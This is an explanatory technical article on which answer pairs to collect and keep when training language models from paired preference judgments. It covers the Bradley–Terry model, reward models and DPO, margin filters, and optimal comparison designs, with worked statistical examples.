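# Which Comparisons to Collect When Learning Preferences from Paired Judgments

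## Learning values from paired judgments

A paired judgment records which of two items a judge prefers. Psychologists and statisticians have used such judgments since the 1920s to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the strength of chess players and the appeal of consumer products. AI developers now use them to train language models. A model writes two answers to the same prompt (the user's request), a person or another AI model picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Labels from people cost money, so developers must choose which pairs to label, and many also discard pairs whose answers seem nearly equal in quality. The harm from discarding these pairs depends on how values are calculated from the comparisons.

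### Why judges compare

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people made fewer errors and took less time when they compared items than when they scored them. This held in all seven of their experiments, even though scores can carry more information. A score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, and two scores are enough to work out the comparison. Each experiment had 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph, while others saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. On city distances, people who gave numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, against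 17% for people who compared. On the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. The advantage shrank to two points for advertising taglines, where no true answer exists and the researchers counted disagreements instead.

People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Scores also depend on how each judge uses the scale, since one judge's 4 may be another's 3. To measure the effect, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 on a standard 0-to-1 index of agreement, while those from ratings reached 0.697.

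Each comparison yields at most one bit, so comparisons lead to better final estimates only where judges are consistent enough when comparing. Comparisons also don't set an absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues could rank the paintings from comparisons alone, but they needed the ratings to place that ranking on a five-point scale.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from wins and losses to values takes a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Every item i has one number, its value vᵢ, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is

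P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))).

The S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function, often written σ, so the formula shortens to σ(vᵢ − vⱼ). The difference vᵢ − vⱼ is called the gap and is measured in log-odds. If item i beats item j with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the gap is the natural logarithm of those odds.

| Gap (log-odds) | Chance that the better item wins | Odds |
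|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each equal increase in the gap adds less certainty than the one before. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. A pair is close if its gap is small and wide if its gap is large. Developers never see the gap itself, so they judge closeness by several proxies, which can disagree.

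The gap between two items depends on the judges as well as the items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the difference in quality by a noise term, so a less consistent panel of judges shrinks every gap by the same factor. The model also assumes that one number per item is enough, which is often false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways this fails: people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of values can reproduce, and different people want different things.

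### Fitting the values

Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose answer A beat answer B in seven of ten comparisons and B beat answer C in seven of ten, but nobody compared A with C. The most likely gap in value for each compared pair is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. Gaps add, so A lies about 1.69 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time.

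Now suppose that judges do compare A with C and that A wins only seven of ten. No values fit all three results exactly, because this result implies a gap of 0.85 between A and C, while the other two imply 1.69. The maximum likelihood estimate is a compromise, with gaps of about 0.58 for each of the two neighbouring pairs and 1.15 for A against C, which correspond to win rates of 64%, 64% and 76%. With these values, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which for A is 14 out of 20.

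Finding the best values is a convex problem, so a downhill search won't get stuck in a false minimum. But if A had won every comparison, the likelihood would keep rising as A's value grew, and no finite estimate would exist. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on how large the values can be, and show that without one the worst-case error has no bound.

Paired judgments can determine only differences in value. Adding 5 to every value leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so statisticians fix the zero point by convention, commonly by making the values sum to zero. To estimate the difference between two items, the comparisons must link them, directly or through a chain of other items. If judges compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data can't show how the two groups compare. Language-model data are nearly always split this way, because judges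 compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own zero point.

### Reward models and DPO

No one can compare all the answers that a language model might write, so developers fit a function, called a reward model, in place of a list of values. They often build it by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score r (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, training lowers −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), which is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry likelihood with scores in place of values. Each label raises r(a) and lowers r(b), strongly if the reward model had the order wrong and weakly if it already predicted the label with confidence. Since all answers share one set of weights, a label on one pair also changes the scores of answers that no judge has read.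 Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can make mistakes even when one option is much better than the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats the reward model as a target for this optimisation and cautions against taking it for an accurate picture of human values.

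Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same reinforcement-learning problem, in which β is the weight of the penalty for straying. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) for the same probability after training. The problem has an exact solution,

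π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term in Z cancels. The remaining term, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is DPO's implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised the answer's probability. DPO puts this reward into the same loss, −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), and adjusts the language model directly. At β = 0.1, the setting in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, an implicit reward gap of 1 means that the probability of a relative to b has risen by a factor of about 22,000. This change is spread over every word of two long answers, so the change per word is much smaller.

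### Generating, labelling and training

Developers decide which answers to generate, which pairs of those answers to send for labelling, and which of the labelled pairs to train on. Discussions of "data selection" tend not to separate these three decisions.

People can only compare answers that have been generated. The Llama 3 team drew the two answers for each prompt from two different models, partly to make the data more varied. Developers need to choose which pairs to label only when there are more pairs than labels, which happens quickly because ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) argue that because generating another answer is cheap and a human label is expensive, developers should generate many answers and collect labels for the most informative pairs. They distinguish this approach from PILAF, which changes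 how the answers are generated, and from a method by Kveton and colleagues that can also pick a subset of pairs after labelling, to save computation.

Selection before labelling uses only what is known in advance, and it saves the cost of labelling every pair it rejects. Selection on labels uses the judges' responses to decide which pairs to keep, so it saves no labelling costs. It can also make the judges look more decisive than they were by removing hesitant verdicts and keeping confident ones.

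### Margin filters

A margin filter discards every pair whose measured margin, which is any observed proxy for the gap, falls below a threshold. Llama 3's annotators marked each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the team used only pairs with the top two grades to train its reward model and for DPO. This filter selects pairs by their labels, so it was applied after the annotators had already compared the answers.

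In other work, the margin comes from an AI judge that scores each answer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and keeping the pair only if the scores differ by at least 2, or by 1 for safety data. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), on training models to reframe how people explain events in their lives, uses the same pairing with a minimum difference of 0.5. Pairing best with worst favours wide margins even without a threshold. The label and the margin also come from the same two scores, so an error in the scores affects both. Raising the threshold can discard most of the data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference in rating from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

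Developers most often cite noise as their reason for discarding close pairs. At a gap of 0.5, the worse answer wins 38% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is not a defect in the data, because the learner infers the size of the gap from the 62–38 split. The argument from noise is stronger where judges do worse on close pairs than the model predicts, which may well happen. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls low-margin pairs common and harmful, and reports that a reward model's scores contradict the label in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, though either the label or the reward model may be wrong in those cases. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over successive batches of labelling, because the improving models gave annotators two good answers to choose between. A fixed threshold would therefore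 discard more and more of the data as a model gets better.

Some developers worry that pairs with small margins disrupt training itself. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, filter out pairs with only a marginal difference in safety because they say such pairs give weak or misleading signals and can destabilise DPO. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, cites earlier work for the claim that very small margins "induce optimization conflict". One plausible mechanism is that DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so any wording they share gets pushed both ways. The Llama 3 team suspected this was happening to formatting marks that appear in both answers, and left those marks out of the loss. But two answers can be equally good without sharing much wording. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*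 points out that when DPO starts from its own reference model, every pair has the same weight in the first update, however small its rating gap.

The most obvious reason to use fewer pairs is that it saves training time. A developer who can predict a pair's margin before labelling it also avoids paying to label pairs that won't be used.

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues had experts compare half of all possible pairs of paintings within each category, because with too few comparisons the order of paintings of similar quality would depend heavily on indirect inference. A margin filter accepts that dependence. Because gaps in quality add, a learner can in principle rank A just above B from judgments of each against a much worse C, without a direct comparison of A and B. It is uncertain whether this works well enough with real judges and limited budgets. If it doesn't, the learner will distinguish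 good from bad but not good from slightly better.

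## What makes a pair close

Papers use "margin" for at least five proxies for the gap between two answers. These proxies have different units, and a pair near zero on one can have a large value on another.

### Five measures of the margin

| Measure | How developers obtain it | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Rating difference | Score each answer separately and subtract | Both answers got the same score |
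| Annotator agreement | Have several people compare the answers and count votes | The votes split evenly |
| Reward model difference | Subtract the reward model's two scores | The reward model ranks neither answer higher |
| DPO's implicit reward difference | Compare a trained language model with its starting point | Training has favoured neither answer |
| Log-probability difference | Compute how probable each answer is under the starting model | The starting model was equally likely to write either |

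Rating differences take no extra work to obtain when a dataset already contains ratings, which is partly why Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use them in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They report that computing a measure of difficulty from DPO losses for 60,000 pairs takes about 20 minutes on eight high-end processors, half as long as training on the whole dataset. But a one-point difference in rating need not correspond to a fixed difference in log-odds. Moving from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale may change an answer's chance of winning more than moving from 9 to 10. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* accordingly treats a difference in rubric scores as only a proxy for a difference in calibrated reward. Rating differences also can't reveal wrong labels if the labels came from the ratings, because the higher-rated answer is then preferred by definition and the margin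 is never negative.

Votes convert to a gap more directly. If all annotators share the same values and differ only by chance, the vote ratio estimates the odds, so a four-to-one vote suggests a gap of about 1.39, the natural log of 4. This estimate is rough when there are few annotators. At a true gap of 0.5, three independent annotators all agree on about 30% of pairs, and 18% of those unanimous votes are for the worse answer. Vote shares also differ from the grades that Llama 3's annotators gave, such as "significantly better". A grade records how strongly one person prefers an answer, and other people may not share that preference.

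A reward model trained on the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives scores in log-odds, so the difference between two scores estimates the gap in the right units. Other reward models are trained to predict annotators' 1-to-5 ratings, so their differences are in rating points. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement, examines both types. Either type can give the rejected answer the higher score, and this negative margin means that the label or the reward model is wrong. That is a different problem from a pair being close, but a minimum threshold on the margin discards both kinds of pair.

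The last two measures are closely related. With π₀ again standing for the starting model, or reference model, and π for the trained one, DPO's implicit reward difference between answers a and b is

β · [(log π(a) − log π(b)) − (log π₀(a) − log π₀(b))].

The second bracket is the log-probability difference under the reference model, so the implicit reward difference is β times how much training has changed the log-probability difference. The implicit reward difference is zero for every pair until training begins, so developers compute it partway through training, or from another model that has already been through DPO. Whether a pair is close by this measure therefore depends on the model and on when the difference is computed. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) bases a selection method on this difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards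 Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, interpret it as the difficulty of a pair for the model in training. They argue that a pair's usefulness also depends on that model, and that a pair can help one model and harm another.

The log-probability difference under the reference model measures how much more likely the model was to write one answer than the other, not which answer is better. A fluent false statement can be as probable as a true one. Length also matters, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Developers can reduce this effect by averaging the log-probability over words.

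These measures agree only in part. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answer pairs with ratings from AI judges, Pang and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between rating differences and a strong reward model's score differences. DPO's implicit rewards agree less well with other measures. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.3 between them and UltraFeedback's rating differences. Even a version of DPO that used the rating differences during training reached only about 0.34. *Less is More* (2025) found a weak correlation between implicit margins and those of a separate reward model. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative margins under the reward model.

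*Less is More* combines the measures and gives low priority to any pair with a low margin on even one of them. This protects against a single faulty measure, but it also makes close pairs even less likely to be selected.

### Thresholds in use

A threshold makes sense only on the scale it was set for. Arif and colleagues score answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and require a difference of more than 0.3 between the two answers. The preferred answer must also score no more than 0.5, so that the model doesn't learn to favour a toxic answer just because the other is worse. For gender bias, the minimum difference is 0.1. The bias score is the average of two measures, one for gendered words in the text and one for how unevenly the model divides probability between male and female words. If one answer does better on the first measure and worse by the same amount on the second, the margin is zero.

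*DharmaOCR* makes the required margin depend on quality. Its AI judge scored transcriptions of scanned pages from 0 to 1,000 for completeness, precision, formatting and structure, and the developers averaged the four scores. They discarded a pair if both transcriptions scored below 800. They required a difference of at least 400 if the better one scored from 800 to 899, and at least 200 if it scored 900 or more. A 250-point difference is therefore enough for a pair scoring 950 and 700 but not for one scoring 890 and 640. These rules and some further quality checks left 49,170 of 237,260 candidate pairs, or about 21%.

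A log-probability filter can instead keep pairs with differences near zero and discard the extremes. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. The model writes both answers in each pair, the preferred one from a clear or enlarged view of the image and the rejected one from a damaged view. The researchers keep a pair only if its log-probability difference falls within the central 95% of the distribution, which ran from −0.174 to 0.208, with a median of 0.015. They reason that pairs with extreme differences are less effective for training.

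The rule, together with a loose limit on awkward text, removed 287 of 5,733 pairs. The researchers then checked the result by giving a separate language model a good and a bad human answer to each question and asking it to score the pair against them. By this test, 510 of the original pairs were invalid, because the preferred answer was poor or the rejected one was better. The filter had removed 236 of these, so 82% of the pairs it removed were invalid, compared with about 5% of those it kept. In this dataset, invalid pairs were concentrated at the extremes of the log-probability margin.

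Raising the minimum rating difference can also change where the training data come from. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a teacher model wrote the preferred answer in about 30% of pairs when the minimum was one or two points, and in 35% to 38% when it was three to five points. Comparing thresholds therefore also means comparing data with different mixes of writers.

### How common close pairs are

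UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 pairs, with ratings that go up to ten. Pang and colleagues report that the ratings differ by less than one point in about half of these pairs, and that the same is true of a smaller set of 7,000 pairs from the data company Argilla. But the paper's own counts for UltraFeedback put 18,653 pairs (about 31%) below a difference of 1 and 30,653 (half) below 1.5. The ratings in the paper's examples move in half-point steps, so a difference below 1.5 is a difference of one point or less, which probably explains the mismatch. A filter requiring a difference of more than one point would therefore discard half the dataset.

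Of these close pairs, 7,387 (about 12% of the whole dataset) differ by less than 0.5, which makes them ties on a scale with half-point steps. The dataset still marks one answer in each pair as preferred, although the ratings provide no basis for that choice.

### Four pairs that measure near zero

The tied pairs that Pang and colleagues print have little in common. In one near-duplicate pair, the prompt asks for a creative word to complete a sentence about a brainstorming session. Both answers choose "infuse", and both scored 8. They differ only in that one infuses ideas "into" the session and the other "to" it. A label on this pair shows at most which preposition the judge prefers, and may show only which answer the judge happened to click. Even a careful judge's label would be little evidence of what people want from an assistant.

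Another prompt is "Hello! How have you been?" One answer explains that an AI doesn't have feelings and offers to help. The other says that it is doing well and asks the same question back. Both scored 7, but each has a merit that the other lacks, so this is a trade-off pair. A judge who picks the friendly answer has put warmth above accuracy about what an AI is, and a developer could use that information in many other conversations. The *DharmaOCR* average can hide the same kind of trade-off. A transcription with every word but poor formatting can tie with a neat one that omits a line, and a label would show which fault the judge minds more.

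Votes can also cancel across people. Suppose half the population prefers answer A by a gap of 3 and the other half prefers B by the same gap. A wins 95% of comparisons in the first group and 5% in the second, so it wins 50% overall, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If the groups are 60% and 40% of the population, A wins 59% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.37, a mild preference that nobody holds. Labels on such a pair are informative if the developer records who gave them, because a few from each group would reveal the two strong preferences. Without that record, more labels only refine the estimate of the overall average.

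Reward-model scores may not show the conflict at all. *Diverging Preferences* looked at pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving out those where everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. Reward models predicted score differences for these pairs similar to those for pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority verdict. Filtering by reward-model scores would therefore tend to keep disputed pairs that filtering by votes would tend to discard. These disagreements were between individual annotators and need not reflect differences between social groups.

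Judges may also split evenly because they can't tell which answer is better. Two long proofs might look equally convincing to people who can't find the error in one of them. The gap is close to zero for these judges but would be very wide for a mathematician. Their labels don't show which proof is correct, though they may reflect a preference for confident wording or clear layout. A milder form of this problem may explain another tie in UltraFeedback, between two answers to the question of whether several people can play the video game *Final Fantasy VI* together. Both answers say yes, and one adds a description of a multiplayer mode. A judge who doesn't know the game can't tell whether the description is accurate, and therefore whether it should raise or lower the score.

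A margin reduces each pair to one number, so a threshold can't distinguish these four cases. Developers can often distinguish them with information they already have or could easily collect. Comparing the two texts identifies near-duplicates. Separate scores for accuracy, tone and other qualities show a trade-off, and annotators' identities show a split between groups. For pairs that ordinary judges can't assess, a developer could ask a few experts to judge a sample and check whether the even split disappears.

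Some evidence suggests that most close pairs are not near-duplicates. Pang and colleagues measured how different the two answers in each pair were by using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. They found that pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have larger distances, the opposite of what one would expect if most close pairs were near-duplicates. The researchers call this negative correlation counterintuitive and suggest that the embedding model may be at fault. It could also arise because many close pairs contain quite different answers of similar overall merit, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether those pairs are trade-offs, disputes or failures of judgment.

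### Error in the measured margin

Even a well-chosen measure has error, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the AI ratings they rely on may be noisy or inaccurate. Subtracting one rating from another increases random error. Suppose each rating equals the answer's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 0.99 points.

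Take a pair whose true difference is 0.5 points and a filter that requires a measured difference of at least 1. The better answer comes out ahead by 1 or more in 30.7% of cases. The worse answer comes out ahead by 1 or more in 6.5%. So about 37% of such pairs pass the filter, and about 17% of those that pass have the wrong answer marked as better. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| True difference (points) | Share that passes a threshold of 1 | Share of those in the wrong order |
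|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | No correct order |
| 0.5 | 37% | 17% |
| 1 | 52% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 84% | Under 1% |

The filter improves the ordering. Without it, 31% of pairs with a true difference of 0.5 points would be in the wrong order. But it is poor at detecting close pairs, since it keeps nearly a third of exact ties and rejects 30% of pairs that truly differ by 1.5 points. It also makes the pairs it keeps look further apart than they are. Pairs with a true difference of 0.5 points pass only when error has pushed the two ratings apart, so those that pass have an average measured difference of about 1.6 points. A developer who takes 1.6 as the strength of the preference will overstate that strength threefold. Selecting pairs by their labels can also distort the fitted values.

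More ratings would help if their errors were independent. Averaging four ratings per answer halves the standard deviation of the error. Only 16% of the pairs with a true difference of 0.5 then pass the threshold, and fewer than 1% of those are in the wrong order. The improvement may be much smaller with a single AI judge. A judge that overrates long answers will do so all four times, so a close pair can pass the threshold just because one answer is longer.

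## How much one comparison reveals about the items in it

Suppose a developer could measure every gap without error and discard exactly the closest pairs. The information lost would depend on how much a label on each of those pairs would have reduced uncertainty about the items' values. This is simplest to calculate when every item has its own unknown value, as a chess player does, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The calculation has to be extended for reward models, whose scores depend on features of the answers.

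### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how sharply a label narrows the estimate of an unknown quantity. Write d for the gap between two items, p = σ(d) for the chance that the first one wins, and y for the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to d works out at y − p. The information is the variance of this slope, which is the variance of a coin toss with probability p:

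λ = p(1 − p).

The information that one label gives about the gap between two items, λ, is largest when either item is equally likely to win (p = 1/2), where it equals 0.25. It approaches zero as the result becomes certain. After n labels on one pair, the estimated gap has a variance of about 1/(nλ), so its standard error, the typical size of the mistake, is about 1/√(nλ).

| Gap (log-odds) | Chance that the better item wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
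|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 68 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 152 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 354 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 906 |

A comparison reveals the most about the gap between two items when they are evenly matched. Labels on these pairs are the noisiest, which is the usual reason for discarding them, but the win rate also responds most to the gap there. Information equals the squared slope of the win rate divided by the noise variance. Both the slope and the noise variance equal p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, so the information does too, and it is largest at p = 1/2. It falls slowly as the gap grows from zero, so a pair with a gap of 1 still gives 79% of the maximum.

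This information is about the size of the gap. Pairs with a wide gap are much more useful for learning only which item is better. At a gap of 3, a single label gives the right order 95% of the time, while at a gap of 0.5 a majority vote needs more than 40 labels to be that reliable. But a developer who picks a pair because one item is clearly better has little left to learn about the order.

The advantage of close pairs also depends on the kind of label. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, derive the variance of the estimates for six models of comparison. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, one of the six, uses the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic curve. Information still peaks at an even match, but at a 95% win rate it is 35% of the peak, compared with 19% under Bradley–Terry. In another model, the judge reports the size of the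 difference as a number, with the same amount of random error for every pair, so all pairs are equally informative.

Graded verdicts lie between these extremes. Suppose judges mark each preference as strong or slight, and half the verdicts on an even match are strong. In the logistic version of this model, a graded label at a gap of 3 then gives 36% as much information as a graded label on an even match. Without grades, the figure is 18%. The grades that Llama 3's annotators gave should therefore make pairs with a wide gap somewhat less wasteful, if the developer fits a model that uses the grades.

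When judges can declare a tie, an evenly matched pair may not be the most informative. In the Davidson model, which adds ties to Bradley–Terry, an even match is the most informative only if fewer than two-thirds of even matches end in a tie. Above that rate, a pair with a moderate gap between its items is more informative.

### A design as a network

A design gives each pair a share w of the labelling budget, and the shares add up to one. Each pair then contributes wλ units of information per label in the whole budget. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model*, add these contributions into an information matrix,

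M = Σ wᵢⱼ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Each diagonal entry is the total information from the pairs that include one item. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the information from one pair. Since only differences in value matter, one item's value can be fixed at zero, and its row and column deleted. With m items, that leaves a matrix with m − 1 rows and columns, and dividing its inverse by the number of labels N gives the variances and covariances of the estimated values.

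A matrix of this form is called the Laplacian of a graph. The items are the points of the graph, and a link of strength wλ joins every pair with a positive share of the budget. The graph behaves like an electrical circuit in which each link is a resistor with resistance 1/(wλ). If Vᵢⱼ is the resistance of the whole circuit between items i and j, the variance of the estimated gap between them is Vᵢⱼ/N. Resistances along a chain add up, and extra routes between two items lower the resistance between them. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that with enough comparisons per pair, the relative error in the items' estimated quality scales with the square root of the graph's resistance.

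A learner without direct comparisons of two close items, A and B, can still rank them by judging each against a much worse item C, but this takes many more labels. If A and B are 0.5 apart and C is 3 below B, measuring the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 68 labels by direct comparison. Going through C takes about 1,800, because C is far from both items, each comparison gets only half the labels, and the variances of the two estimates add. Even if C lies exactly halfway between A and B, the indirect route takes about 260 labels.

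### Three criteria for a good design

A design that measures one gap well may measure another badly, so statisticians need a criterion for comparing designs as a whole.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the joint confidence region for all the values as small as possible. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, use a theorem about graphs to write this determinant as a sum over spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect all the items without forming a loop. Each tree contributes the product of its links' strengths to the sum. If the links don't connect all the items, there are no spanning trees and the determinant is zero.

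An A-optimal design minimises the average of the variance Vᵢⱼ over all pairs. The two criteria can disagree. Suppose ten items are equally good and a developer divides the budget equally among only nine pairs, the fewest that can connect them. Comparing one item with each of the others (a star) gives the same determinant as comparing the items in a chain (a path), because each has one spanning tree and all links have equal strength. But the average of V is 65 for the star and 132 for the path, where the items at opposite ends are nine links apart. *Optimal BIBD-extended designs* (2019) likewise notes that A- and D-optimal designs differ when an experimenter uses the fewest possible pairs. Spreading the budget over all 45 pairs is better than either, with an average of 36.

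A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction error over all pairs. For paired comparisons, the right measure of this error is λᵢⱼVᵢⱼ, N times the variance of the predicted win rate divided by the noise variance of a single label.

D- and G-optimality turn out to select the same designs. This follows from the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition, under which a design is D-optimal if and only if

λᵢⱼVᵢⱼ ≤ m − 1 for every pair,

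with equality for every pair that it uses. Moving a small share of the budget to pair i–j changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate of λᵢⱼVᵢⱼ − (m − 1). If this rate is positive for any pair, shifting labels there improves the design. If it is positive for none, no improvement is possible, because the logarithm of the determinant has no false peaks. In any design, the average of λᵢⱼVᵢⱼ, weighted by the shares, is exactly m − 1, so the largest value can't be lower than that. A D-optimal design reaches this limit and is therefore also G-optimal.

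A developer can also use the condition to check a filter. Pairs with λV above m − 1 would be worth collecting more labels for, whatever their margin.

### Why the best design depends on the values

The best choice of pairs depends on λ, which depends on the gaps that the labels are meant to measure. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, meaning that it is best only for particular values of those gaps. This problem doesn't arise if the information in a comparison is the same whatever the gap. That is true of least squares, which Osting, Brune and Osher (2014) use to fit rankings in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*. Choosing pairs then becomes a problem about graphs alone, such as maximising a standard measure of how well connected a graph is.

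The Bradley–Terry model is easiest to design for when all items have equal values, because every link then has λ = 0.25 and the best design divides the budget equally among all pairs. Bailey and Cameron write in *Combinatorics of optimal designs* that the statistician Jack Kiefer proved the underlying result about spanning trees in 1958 and that graph theorists proved it again in 1974.

Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, solved the case of three items completely. If the items are equally spaced and each beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, a D-optimal design gives about 38% of the comparisons to each neighbouring pair and 23% to the best and worst items. The share for best against worst falls as the spacing grows, and reaches zero at odds of about 2.9 to 1, when each item beats the next 74% of the time. At wider spacings, comparing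 the best item with the worst is a poorer use of a label than comparing neighbours.

There are several ways to plan without knowing the values. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to get rough estimates, then using the design that is best for those estimates. Graßhoff and Schwabe propose maximin efficient designs, which are chosen to perform as well as possible in the worst case over all possible values. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (2005) starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values based on what the experimenter already believes, and picks the pairs that should add the most information to it.

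### Designs that use the fewest pairs

Connecting m items takes at least m − 1 pairs. Kahle and colleagues prove that if a design with m − 1 pairs is D-optimal, its pairs link the items in a path, so no item appears in more than two pairs. A star, in which every other item is compared with one common baseline, is therefore never D-optimal for four or more items.

Their proof first notes that the m − 1 links must form a tree, because a loop would leave some item unconnected. In the best design on any tree, all links get equal shares. The researchers then show that removing an item at the end of a branch leaves a design that is D-optimal for the remaining items. Repeating this would reduce any tree other than a path to a star on four items, and they used computer algebra to show that no values make that star optimal.

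A shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose an item A is linked to three others. At least two of them, say B and C, are both better than A or both worse. The gap between B and C is then no wider than the larger of their gaps to A. Comparing B and C directly is therefore at least as informative as the less informative of their comparisons with A, so the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition fails. The same argument rules out a path that doubles back, so the path must follow the order of the values. A D-optimal design that uses as few pairs as possible therefore compares only neighbours in rank, which are the closest pairs available.

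The path through neighbours is not always D-optimal. Number the items in order of value. Kahle and colleagues show that it is D-optimal exactly when, for every pair i and j,

λᵢⱼ × (the sum of 1/λ over the neighbouring pairs from i to j) ≤ 1.

In other words, n labels comparing i and j directly would measure their gap no more precisely than the chain from i to j with n labels on each link. For two neighbours, the left side is exactly 1. For equally spaced items, the condition is hardest to satisfy when the items are two steps apart, so the threshold is again odds of about 2.9 to 1, however many items there are.

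### An example with four items

Suppose four items are ranked from best to worst, and each beats the next with odds of 3 to 1. Because gaps add, odds multiply, so an item beats the one two steps below it with odds of 9 to 1 and the one three steps below it with odds of 27 to 1. For items one, two and three steps apart, the gaps are 1.10, 2.20 and 3.30, the win rates are 75%, 90% and 96%, and the information per label is 0.1875, 0.09 and 0.0344.

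The path through neighbours is D-optimal here. The left side of the condition is 0.09 × (2/0.1875) = 0.96 for items two steps apart and 0.0344 × (3/0.1875) = 0.55 for items 1 and 4, which are three steps apart. Each neighbouring pair on the path gets a third of the labels, so the gap between neighbours has V = 3/0.1875 = 16. Variances add along the path, so V is 32 for two steps and 48 for three.

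Now suppose a margin filter drops every pair with a gap below 2. It removes all three neighbouring pairs and leaves 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4, which still connect the items, but in the chain 3–1–4–2. If each pair gets a third of the labels, 1–3 and 2–4 have V = 3/0.09, or about 33, and 1–4 has V = 3/0.0344, or about 87. The only route from 1 to 2 runs through 4, so the gap between them has V = 87 + 33 = 120. The route from 2 to 3 uses all three links and has V = 154.

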